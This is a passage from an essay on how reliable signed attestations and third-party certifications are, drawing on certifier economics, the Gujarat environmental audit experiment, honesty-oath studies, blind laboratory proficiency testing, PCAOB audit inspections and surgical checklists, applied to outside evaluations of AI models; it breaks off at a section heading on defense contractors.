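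As an extreme example, suppose goods are worth anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and testing is free. If buyers assume that a good without a certificate is worthless, every seller wants a certificate. The certifier can give one to every seller who pays. Certified goods then sell for the average value of $50, and the certifier can charge nearly that much. If it instead published each good's exact value for a flat fee, its best fee would be $25. Only sellers of the better half of the goods would pay, so it would earn an average of $12.50 per seller. The certifier therefore makes nearly four times as much from a certificate with a likelihood ratio of 1, without making a false statement.

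Reputation cannot improve matters here because the certifier is already honest, but competition between certifiers can. Lizzeri showed that it may lead to full disclosure. Real certifiers often reveal little. According to *Coarse Grades*, those that award pass/fail labels, such as the product-safety company Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep exact test results confidential. A pass/fail label can still be informative if the standard is hard to meet.

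*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a certifier that can take bribes. In each period a new producer arrives with a good of quality between 0 and 1. The certifier can measure the quality perfectly at some cost, or skip the test and offer to certify the good as top quality in return for a bribe. Buyers discover the true quality after using the good, and they never trust the certifier again after one false certificate.

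Honesty then depends on whether the certifier's future income is worth more than the bribe. For example, a certifier whose tests cost nothing might charge 0.25, the price that would earn a monopolist the most. Half of all producers would buy a certificate, so it would earn an average of 0.125 per period. The most dangerous bribe is 0.75, or six periods' honest income. The certifier will refuse it only if income next period is worth at least about 86 percent as much to it as income today. If difficulties in paying bribes halved their value to the certifier, 75 percent would be enough.

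In this model, an honest certifier has to charge high fees, sometimes higher than a monopolist would otherwise choose, because a certifier with thin profits has little to lose by lying. One large certifier is also easier to keep honest than several small ones, since splitting the market splits the future income that each would lose if caught. Future income also explains why producers might hire a certifier at all. If ten producers take turns to sell, each would have to value next period's income at 96 percent or more of today's to stay honest about its own goods, while the certifier, who works in every period, can manage with less. But a single producer who sold in every period would need only 67 percent, so a developer that constantly releases AI models could have more to lose from a lie than its certifier does.

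All of this depends on buyers discovering false certificates. Buyers usually notice a bad product, but readers told that a biology test was run five times may never learn that it was run only twice. By a rough calculation, if readers discovered only one false certificate in ten, the certifier in the example would have reason to stay honest only if it valued next period's income at more than 98 percent of today's. Reputation is therefore a much better guarantee of claims about results that experience will test than of claims about procedure.

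*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) added a second problem, that clients can shop around for a favorable rating. The certifiers in its model are credit rating agencies with imperfect information. The issuer of an investment sees an agency's proposed rating first and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand these incentives, while others take every rating at face value. If an investment with an inflated rating defaults, investors can tell that the agency lied, and the agency loses its future profits.

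An agency in this model inflates its ratings whenever the fee exceeds the expected cost to its reputation, which is the deterrence condition again. If a bad investment has a 20 percent chance of exposing the agency, and exposure would cost it $5 million, the agency will lie for any fee above $1 million. Agencies have more incentive to lie in a boom, when defaults are rare and more investors are trusting. In Bolton and colleagues' two-period version of the model, agencies always inflate ratings in the second period, and are honest in the first only if they value future profits more than present ones.

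Shopping for ratings can mislead investors even when every agency is honest. If two agencies each independently mistake a bad investment for a good one 20 percent of the time, an issuer with a bad investment has a 36 percent chance of getting at least one good rating, and it can suppress a bad one. This is the rerun problem with certifiers in place of runs. Bolton and colleagues found that one honest agency serves the market better than two if enough investors are trusting, but that two honest agencies are still better than one that lies.

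Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, likewise found that rating agencies inflate ratings more under competition than under monopoly. This is compatible with Lizzeri's result because his certifiers could only withhold information, and competition forces them to disclose it. When certifiers can lie, or clients can hide bad results, competition gives clients more chances to find a lenient certifier. AI evaluations seem closer to this second case, at least while developers choose their own certifiers and may keep bad reports private.

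Bolton and colleagues' remedy has three parts. The issuer pays up front, whatever the rating, which removes the reward for inflating it. The agency must publish every rating it produces, which ends open shopping for ratings, though issuers could still shop through informal conversations beforehand. Someone must also supervise the agencies' methods, because an agency that has already been paid has little reason to work hard. Changing the fee alone may achieve little. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, showed that a certifier restricted to flat fees can earn just as much by disclosing less, for instance by giving some good and bad products the same certificate. Their certifier never lies, so the result doesn't count against flat fees as a cure for lying, but it is a good reason to regulate disclosure as well.

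Vague certificates can discourage bribery. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) notes that nobody would bribe a certifier whose certificate reveals nothing. But such a certificate also gives producers no reason to improve their goods. A developer sure of getting a certificate whether or not it completed the protocol would have no reason to pay for the last three runs.

In AI, philanthropists and developers currently pay for most outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of "rubber stamping" if auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate. They suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay instead. Insurers are a natural choice because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any of these arrangements, because there is little evidence on how well they work. However, a randomised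 experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did test a change in who chose and paid environmental auditors.

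## Randomised experiments on signing and on auditors' honesty

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more heavily polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent the readings to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme was strict on paper. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

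Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably often reporting measurements they had not taken. In those cases, their claim to have followed the procedure was false, whatever the plant's true pollution.

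The researchers and the regulator tried a different arrangement at 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They chose 233 plants at random to follow new rules for two years and left the other 240 in the ordinary system. Under the new rules, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and usually left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges remeasured a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

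Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same surprise visits to a sample of plants in the ordinary system. The auditors of those plants had reported 93 percent of readings for particulates, an air pollutant, as within the legal limit. In these back-checks, only 41 percent were. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit, with 73 percent between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-check readings. If plants had caused the bunching by aiming to pass narrowly, the back-check readings would have bunched too. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

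Even if these auditors never failed a plant within the limit, a passing report on particulates had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.13. It should have raised a reader's confidence in the plant's compliance from 41 to 44 percent.

The reports were more informative when all eight pollutants in the analysis are taken together, and the new rules improved them a great deal.

| All pollutants | Ordinary system | New rules |
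|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Highest possible likelihood ratio of a passing reading | 1.5 | 7 |

The percentages are shares of readings, not of plants, and the third row is the difference between the first two. The last row again rests on the assumption that auditors never failed a reading that should have passed. On these figures, a reader who saw a passing result could be at most 66 percent confident in it under the ordinary system, and 92 percent under the new rules. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with 39 percent of the auditors' particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks.

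In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could test whether the new rules had changed how firms reported or had only attracted more honest auditors. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. Comparing each firm's readings with back-checks gave a result in the same direction, but it was less certain because there were far fewer readings to compare. A firm's name and qualifications were therefore a poor guide to whether its report was true, and a reader would have done better to ask who had hired the firm and whether anyone would check its work.

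The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new rules contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got all the parts together. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each part separately and get meaningful estimates. The researchers also doubted that some parts would work alone. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take higher pay without changing how they audited. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, as it does in economic models of certifiers paid by their clients.

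When the bonus for accuracy began, reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the ordinary system. This is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, but it started for all the auditors at once, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

Plants also polluted less once their auditors became more truthful. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of that difference, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly, because the cuts came mainly from the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator's own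 inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power, compared with under 10 percent for readings less than 50 percent over the limit.

In January 2015, the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for its audits, according to 3ie, a non-profit organization that supported the study.

### A reporting checklist for animal experiments

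The auditors in Gujarat knew that somebody might check their readings. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019), by contrast, tested a declaration that nobody checked. The trial concerned the ARRIVE guidelines, a British list of what scientists should report about animal experiments. For example, a paper should say whether the team assigned animals to treatments at random, and whether the people who measured the results knew which treatment each animal had received.

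The trial took place in 2015 at PLOS ONE, a large scientific journal. The researchers randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts into two groups. For one group, the journal told authors that their paper could not advance until they had completed a checklist giving the page where they had dealt with each ARRIVE item. But if no checklist arrived, the journal asked once more and then let the paper proceed without one. It never compared a checklist with the manuscript. The authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial.

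The journal accepted 672 of the papers. Two trained assessors scored each one without knowing which group it belonged to, and a third settled their disagreements. No paper in either group met all 38 items on the list. The median paper met 37 percent of the relevant items in the ordinary group and 40 percent in the checklist group. The only item that improved significantly was the share of papers that adequately described the animals' living conditions, such as lighting and food, which rose from 52 to 74 percent.

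Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 301 came with a completed checklist. These papers did no better than the group as a whole, and none of them followed the guidelines.

Full compliance is a strict standard, and the assessors often disagreed about what some items required. The researchers had designed the trial to detect large improvements, such as a rise from 30 to 50 percent on a single item, so it could also have missed modest ones. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the share of papers that said whether the team had assigned animals at random rose from 29 to 42 percent. The share that reported blind assessment of the results, the item closest to the blind grading in the biology example, rose only from 18.8 to 19.2 percent.

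The trial measured what the papers reported, which may differ from what happened in the laboratory. A team might have measured its results blind and forgotten to mention it. The request also came after the experiments were over, so it could only affect the write-up. Most authors still did not add the missing sentences to their manuscripts, which would have been much easier than repeating an experiment.

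Carelessness is a more likely explanation than deceit. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 papers from 2018 and found 18 that declared compliance with ARRIVE. None came close to complying. Three papers in the study included a checklist, and some of the answers contradicted the paper or dismissed important items, such as the animals' health, as "not relevant". The study concluded that whoever filled in the checklists had either spent very little time on them or knew little about animal welfare.

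Checklists may work better when somebody reads them. Hair and colleagues cite studies of the Nature journals, where reporting improved after a checklist became compulsory and editors became heavily involved. Those studies compared papers from before and after the change, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the editors' involvement is an obvious possible explanation for the difference. The same involvement would be a lot of work at PLOS ONE, which was receiving about 44,000 submissions a year. Just asking for the checklist raised the median time a paper spent in the editorial office there from six days to nine.

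### Signing at the top of the form

Researchers have also looked for cheaper ways to make declarations more honest. In 2012, Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people told the truth more often if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. The idea was that an early signature makes people think about ethics before they have a chance to cheat. The paper described two laboratory experiments with a total of 161 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 policies at a car insurer. Customers who signed at the top reported driving 10 percent more miles than those who signed at the bottom. This looked like honesty, because people who drive less usually pay less for insurance.

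Governments tried having people sign at the beginning of a form rather than the end, but later experiments did not support the idea. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new experiments with 5,794 participants and found no effect in any of them. One directly repeated the 2012 paper's first laboratory experiment, with 1,235 participants instead of 101. The 2012 paper's five authors all co-authored the 2020 paper.

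They also posted the data from the insurance experiment, and other researchers soon noticed problems in them. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspect data in behavioral science, published strong evidence that somebody had fabricated them. In the data, customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. Thousands of people had supposedly written down their mileage by hand, yet they showed no tendency to round it. Data Colada could not determine who was responsible. The journal retracted the paper that September (*Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, 2021). Data Colada's *Clusterfake* later examined the first laboratory experiment in the same paper.

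The 2012 paper had five authors, but only one had been in contact with the insurer. The other four were in much the same position as a certifier who works from a summary, so their names added little evidence that the experiment had happened as described. The problem came to light only after outsiders could open the file.

FORRT's atlas of replications records only one replication of the 2012 paper, by Kristal and colleagues, and lists its outcome as "failed". That leaves largely open whether signing is better than not signing at all, which Kristal and colleagues were careful not to judge. *Collective Honesty?* compared a signature at the top of a form with no signature. Two of the 20 people who signed exaggerated their results, compared with 9 of the 23 who did not sign. The difference is large, but the sample is small. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which reports seven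 much larger studies, found that written oaths might help, but only a little.

### Which honesty oaths work

The best evidence on wording comes from *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), which tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in the UK and the US. Participants earned money in a sorting task, reported their income, and paid 35 percent of the reported amount as a tax that went to the Red Cross. The researchers knew each person's real income, so they could see who had lied.

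People declared 82.3 percent of their income on average without an oath and 86.2 percent with one, averaged across all 21 versions of the oath. Ten of the versions made a statistically significant difference.

The most successful oath, also one of the plainest, promised honest information "when reporting my final income from the sorting task", where the basic oath said "in this study". In the main estimate, this oath raised the declared share of income by 8.5 percentage points compared with no oath, or by 7.4 points after a correction for the fact that the best of many results is usually best partly by luck. The proportion of people who underreported their income fell from 31 to 19 percent. An oath which noted that misreporting was forbidden did almost as well.

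Grander wording did not help much. Swearing "upon my honor" was not clearly better than no oath, and a promise to earn the trust of fellow citizens raised the declared share by only about half a percentage point. The behavioral scientists who helped design the study were poor at predicting which oaths would work best.

Whether people ticked a box or typed out the whole oath made little difference overall. But for the best oath, typing it out raised the declared share by 12.6 points, while ticking a box raised it by 5. Taking the oath just before reporting income worked slightly better than taking it before the sorting task.

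This suggests that the head of safety in the biology example should sign a promise to report every run of the test, including any that failed, and not just a promise that her report will be honest. The evidence is modest. The best oath beat the basic one by 5.2 points, but no oath was significantly better than the basic one after the researchers corrected for the number of oaths they had compared.

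An oath that everybody takes is useful because it makes some people behave better, but it does not help a reader tell honest people from liars. In this experiment, a reader who knew nothing about a participant should have been 69 percent confident that the participant had reported honestly if there was no oath, and about 81 percent confident if the participant had taken the most effective oath.

### Experts and larger sums

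In the oath experiment, about 5,400 people cheated and together avoided £738 in tax, or roughly 14 pence each. A person who gives up 14 pence to keep a promise might not give up a bonus or delay a product launch. The participants also knew their own income, whereas the head of safety may sincerely promise to report every run without knowing that one of them crashed. An oath can help with that only if it prompts her to check.

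The checklist trial is closer to her situation, since the authors were trained professionals describing their own work, often as part of a team. It suggests that experts will complete a form about a procedure without checking that their answers are right, even when they have no obvious reason to lie. But the authors faced no penalty for wrong answers, and people who sign under threat of prosecution may well take more care.

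The Gujarat experiment is the best comparison because its auditors were commercial firms that had qualified staff and depended on their clients for income. About a third of the passing readings under the ordinary system were false, but that rate may not hold in other industries or in AI. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the ordinary audits were unreliable, and the regulator hardly used them. Duflo and colleagues also accept that auditors have stronger incentives to be accurate in a market with a few big firms, but they note that even very concentrated markets in the US have failed to keep reporting reliable without oversight.

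The finding that the same firm reports differently under different incentives is more likely to apply elsewhere, but the incentives would have to be much larger. In Gujarat, skipping the fieldwork saved an auditor about 26,000 rupees ($520), and the gap between the best and worst rates of pay was $350. In the biology example, making up three runs would save the developer $200,000.

Back-checks would also be harder to arrange. An engineering college can measure a plant's pollution with standard equipment, but rerunning the biology test would need the developer's cooperation and would still mainly support the result claim. Random assignment requires enough interchangeable certifiers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time when they need a long time to learn how a client works.

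None of these experiments measured how often experts sign false statements when a lot of money depends on the answer. Such an experiment would be hard to run, but inspectors in several professions have re-examined signed-off work and counted the faults.

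## Re-inspections of work that had been signed off

A re-inspection is an independent check of work that someone has signed off. If every item in the sample was signed off, the share that fails is the chance that a signed statement from that group is false, so a reader does not need Bayes' theorem. If 20 percent of the signed statements turn out to be false, the reader should be about 80 percent confident in the next one. But these studies cannot provide a likelihood ratio, because inspectors rarely check work that someone refused to sign off. Their figures also depend on how the inspectors chose the cases and what they could see.

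### Test samples in clinical laboratories

American laboratories that run any but the simplest tests on patients must take part in proficiency testing. An outside program sends the laboratory samples whose contents the program knows, then grades the answers. A good grade is evidence about patients' results only if the laboratory treats these samples like patients' samples. The federal rule in *Proficiency Testing Attestation* therefore requires laboratories to test them with the regular patient workload, using their routine staff and methods. A laboratory must also test each sample no more times than it would test a patient's, so it may not average three readings if patients get one.

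The rule (42 CFR 493.801) relies heavily on signatures for enforcement. The analyst and the laboratory's director must both sign a statement that the laboratory tested the proficiency testing samples in the same manner as patient specimens. According to *Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories*, the laboratory must keep the signed form and a record of each step for at least two years. The rule dates from 1992, and CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, still listed the requirement in February 2026.

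The statement is a claim about procedure, and the director may know little about whether it is true. The director can also delegate the signature to a senior colleague. Government inspectors check that the signatures are there, but an analyst who ran a sample three times and recorded only one reading would leave the same paperwork as one who ran it once.

Researchers can check a laboratory without relying on its paperwork by sending it the same material twice, once as a declared test and once disguised as a patient specimen. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) did this in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, using blood with known amounts of lead. They used up to 72 batches of blood and up to 42 certified laboratories. A result counted as unacceptable if it missed the target by more than 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10 percent, whichever was greater.

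The laboratories returned unacceptable results for 4.5 percent of the declared samples and 17.7 percent of the disguised ones. A doctor who judged routine work by the declared results would have underestimated the rate of unacceptable results by a factor of about four.

In the first phase of the study, 13 of 22 laboratories did significantly better on declared samples than on disguised ones, so the gap was not confined to a few bad laboratories. Seven of the 22 passed the declared test but would have failed on their disguised samples, because fewer than 80 percent of those results were acceptable. Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60 percent of laboratories make special efforts on declared samples, but that in most cases the differences are clinically insignificant. Their second conclusion may reassure patients, but it does little to support the signed statement, which is only about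 how the laboratory handled the samples.

The gap measures special treatment because the two sets of samples differed mainly in whether the laboratory knew they were tests. Both sets came from the same batches, went to the same laboratories and were scored in the same way. If a laboratory had handled them alike, its error rates should have differed only by chance. The gap may somewhat overstate the effect of special treatment, because the disguise could have added some errors of its own, for instance if a clinic mislabelled a tube or left it standing too long.

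The study still doesn't count false signatures directly. An analyst may have repeated the test, recalibrated the machine first, or concentrated harder, and it is debatable whether concentrating harder breaks the rule. The study would also miss a false statement from a laboratory that gave its declared samples special treatment if the treatment didn't change the results. The figure of 13 laboratories is therefore a rough estimate of how many broke the rule, and it could be too high or too low.

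Research found the same pattern before the signature became compulsory. LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues (1977), in *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples*, prepared urine samples like those of drug addicts. Hospitals and methadone centers sent them to their usual laboratories as if they came from patients, and the same laboratories received identical samples by mail as part of a federal testing program. Most laboratories did acceptably on the mailed samples, but many did poorly on the disguised ones.

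*Status of drugs-of-abuse testing in urine* (1987) raises a good objection to some earlier studies of drug testing, which is that researchers may have marked laboratories down unfairly by using drug concentrations too low for the laboratories' equipment to detect. This could greatly exaggerate an error rate. But it cannot easily explain a gap in results between identical samples that arrive in different ways, because the equipment would be unable to detect the drug in either case.

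Studies that don't use identical material are harder to interpret. *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* (Reilly, 1999) compared how well New York laboratories identified fungi in declared tests and in specimens from patients. The declared results came from 188 laboratories between 1982 and 1994, and the patient results came from 88 of the same laboratories in 1989 and 1991. Error rates were similar for the yeast *Candida albicans* but significantly higher in the patient specimens for several other common fungi. Reilly noted that the penalties for wrong answers encourage staff to take extra care with declared samples. But the testing program also sent out ideal examples of each fungus, grown in the best conditions, so some of the gap may exist because patients' fungi are harder to identify.

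The same worry has arisen in crime laboratories. *Blind testing in firearms* points out that most proficiency tests there are open and don't resemble real cases in their packaging or paperwork. Examiners are told to treat the tests as ordinary casework, but they can see the difference. Disguised samples are harder to arrange, since someone has to invent a plausible patient or crime, but a program may not need many. Parsons and colleagues suggest that occasional use might discourage laboratories from giving declared samples special care, much as the surprise back-checks in Gujarat were meant to discourage auditors from inventing readings.

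### Audits of listed companies

The auditor of a US-listed company signs a report that contains both a result claim and a procedure claim. The result claim is the auditor's opinion, given with reasonable assurance, that the accounts are fair. The procedure claim is that the audit followed the standards of the regulator, the PCAOB. Each year PCAOB inspectors review several hundred of these audits, reading parts of the working papers and interviewing the staff who did the work.

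The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the inspection report. An audit appears there if the inspectors believe that, when the firm signed, it "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence" for its opinion. Such a finding means the procedure claim was false in a way that mattered. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) gives the example of a company that sells everyday consumer goods. For some business units, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record revenue. It had also used too small a sample in some of its checks on that revenue.

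*PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest rates, which cover 780 audits by 143 firms. The table combines them with 2023 figures from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four US firms | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 34% | 26% | 13% |
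| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |

The years refer to when the inspections took place, and most of the audits covered the previous year's accounts. The figures in the third row are not fully comparable because the 2024 figure leaves out BF Borgers, a firm that US authorities shut down for fraud.

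Every audit in the table carried a signed statement, in much the same words, that it had followed the standards. In the 2025 inspections, inspectors judged that statement wrong for 8 percent of the Big Four's audits and 58 percent of those by foreign firms outside the global networks. A reader who knows only that a qualified auditor signed lacks most of the useful information. Even among the six largest US firms, the rates differ widely. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) gives a range from 5 percent at Deloitte and Ernst & Young to 34 percent at BDO, down from 86 percent at BDO two years earlier.

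An auditor who checks too few invoices has done a deficient audit but may still reach the right conclusion, because most companies' accounts are roughly right to begin with. The PCAOB has a separate category for audits in which an inspection led a company to correct its accounts, or led the auditor to withdraw or revise its opinion on the company's controls. None of the three deficient Deloitte audits in 2025 fell into it. This is limited reassurance, because the inspectors see the auditor's papers and the company's public filings, not the company's own books, and the PCAOB says that it often cannot tell whether the accounts were misstated. The inspections are therefore much better evidence about the procedure claim than about the result claim.

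The rates also do not represent typical audits. Of the 64 Deloitte audits in the 2025 inspection, the PCAOB chose 48 because it thought they carried more risk, 12 at random, and 4 for a team that looks at topical problems. All three deficient audits were among the 48. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors looked at 34 randomly chosen Deloitte audits and found deficiencies in at most three, or 9 percent, compared with about 13 percent of all the Deloitte audits they inspected. The random group is too small to give a precise rate, but one would expect its rate to be lower.

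There is also a bias the other way, because inspectors read only part of each audit, usually the parts they consider hardest or most important. An audit with no finding may therefore contain faults in the parts they didn't read. The PCAOB warns that its results do not represent all of a firm's work and are not necessarily comparable between years or firms. Nobody has worked out how far the two biases cancel.

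#### Did audits really improve in 2025?

The Big Four's rate rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 16 percent in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), and reached 26 percent in 2022 and 2023. PCAOB staff linked the general rise to the pandemic and credited the improvement in 2024 partly to firms bringing teams back on site, training junior staff better and supervising them more closely. The fall to 8 percent in 2025 is harder to explain.

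George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that better auditing accounts for all of the drop from 20 to 8 percent. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that if the trend since 2022 had continued, the rate would have been 17 percent, or 14 percent with 2022 left out. The probability that chance alone produced the drop is about 1 in 14,000, so something real changed, but the change could have been in the inspections.

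Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the PCAOB's board, or less probably the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, to remove findings that the inspectors had proposed. His evidence is circumstantial. The SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the PCAOB's budget and staff. The Big Four's reports for 2024 all carried the same date, whereas the dates on those for 2025 were spread over nine weeks. Ernst & Young's came last, and its rate had also fallen the furthest, from 28 to 5 percent. Kramer concedes that he is adding one speculation to another, and the law keeps the relevant documents secret.

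Favoritism toward the Big Four alone would not easily explain the figures for other firms. The rate at the next group of US firms, which have much less political influence, fell even more steeply, from 52 to 18 percent. A regulator that had become more lenient with everyone could have produced both drops, but then the rate at foreign members of the global networks would probably have fallen too, and it rose slightly.

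Other regulators' figures provide a partial check. CPAB (2026), which inspects auditors of listed companies in Canada, found significant problems in 34 percent of files in 2023, 24 percent in 2024 and 23 percent in 2025. This supports the view that the American improvement in 2024 was real, since Canadian inspectors had no stake in the American figures, but the Canadian rate fell much less than the American rate in 2025. By contrast, Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that the three-year average rate of problems rose from 30 to 33 percent in an international survey covering the six largest global networks. A cautious reader might well put the Big Four's current rate between 8 and 20 percent.

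Jha quotes the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, as saying that the regulator is still working to identify what produced the results. Logothetis also wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to find risky clients and areas, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). At present a firm cannot influence which of its audits the PCAOB picks. An honest firm's assessment would probably help inspectors find more faults, but a less honest firm could use its assessment to steer them away from faults. The resulting deficiency rate would depend partly on what the inspected firm said about itself.

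Some parts of the profession still do much worse than the table suggests. The PCAOB inspects audits of brokerage firms separately, and Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) gives a fault rate of 66 percent for 2025, down from more than 75 percent the year before.

### Surgical safety checklists

Inspectors who open an audit file see what was recorded, which is not always what the auditors did. In an operating room, an observer can watch the procedure and compare it with the record.

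The World Health Organization published a surgical safety checklist in 2008. It lists items, such as the patient's name, the planned operation and any allergies, that the team should confirm aloud before the anesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. A member of staff then records that the team completed the checklist, an attestation that hospitals produce thousands of times a year.

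For *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012), Levy and colleagues sent observers to 142 operations at a children's hospital. The hospital's records showed that teams had completed the part of the checklist before the first cut every time. The observers saw no team complete all of it, and on average teams carried out less than a third of the items. The record was therefore no evidence that a team had completed the checklist, because teams that skipped most of it were also recorded as having completed it.

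Some staff may have ticked the box honestly. Almost every team did confirm the patient's name and the operation, which had been the core of an older safety check, and a nurse may have ticked the box to mean that the team had paused and done that much. The observers probably did not make things look worse than usual, since people generally take more care when somebody is watching. But the study covered one hospital, and others may keep more accurate records.

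Evidence from Ontario covers far more operations, although nobody there watched them. The province required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and they reported using it in well over 90 percent of operations. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with the three months afterwards, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. After adjustment for differences between patients, the share who died in hospital or within 30 days of surgery fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The share with complications barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 percent.

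These results surprised many surgeons, because Haynes and colleagues (2009) had earlier reported that the death rate at eight hospitals around the world fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent after the checklist was introduced. Haynes and colleagues trained the teams and had people on site collecting data. Ontario's hospitals adopted their checklists under a government mandate, with varying amounts of training.

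In *The Checklist Conundrum*, an editorial accompanying the Ontario study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the most likely explanation was that teams had not really used the checklist. Ticking an item protects a patient only if somebody has done what it calls for, and hospitals that must publish their compliance have a reason to report a high figure. Leape also thought that three months was too short for surgical teams to change how they work together.

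Other defenders of the checklist reasonably replied that the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase, and a 20 percent reduction would be well worth having. But the interval excludes anything close to the halving of deaths in the earlier study, so whatever the Ontario teams were doing when they reported using the checklist, it did not have that effect.

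The study cannot show why deaths did not improve. The teams may have skipped items, or they may have completed the checklist faithfully with little benefit because their hospitals were already fairly safe. Leape's explanation fits what Levy and colleagues saw, but their evidence came from a different hospital. The lack of improvement in deaths is poor evidence that the reports were false, because the same result would be expected if the reports were true and the checklist had little effect. Settling the question would have required observers in a random sample of Ontario's operating rooms.

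### What a second look can miss

A re-inspector who works from files faces the same limit as any certifier who sees only documents. In the biology example, an inspector would count the crashed run as a deficiency even if a complete run would have given the same average. The inspector might also fault a team that graded the answers blind but kept no record of it, and pass a team that forged its records well. Interviews, which the PCAOB's inspectors also use, help with both problems but don't remove them.

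Observers avoid this limit, but staff who know they are being watched tend to follow the protocol more closely, so observers will usually underestimate how often people skip steps. Hospitals or companies that agree to admit observers may also be more confident of their own work than those that refuse. The Ontario study largely avoided this selection by including nearly every hospital in the province that performed surgery, but to do so it had to give up direct observation of the teams.

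Disguised samples are better in this respect, because people don't change their behavior for a test they can't recognize. The method requires material of known quality that looks ordinary, which is easy enough to prepare for blood tests but almost impossible for the audit of a large company.

In the biology test, the developer's staff would know which model they were testing, but a certifier could still use the method on the graders. It could mix in answers that other virologists had already graded and see how often the graders agreed with them. It could also give the graders the same answer twice, once in the style of a language model and once reworded to sound like a person. If the grades differed consistently, removing the names had not been enough to keep the grading blind, even though everyone could truthfully sign that they had removed them.

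## Self-certification and external certification compared in the field

Re-inspections show how often signed statements are wrong, but not whether an outsider's signature would have been more reliable. Answering that requires a field that has tried both self-certification and external certification, and American defense contracting comes closest. Companies vouched for their own computer security for years, government assessors checked some of them, and the Pentagon then began requiring many of them to hire outside certifiers.

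### Defense contractors' scores for themselves

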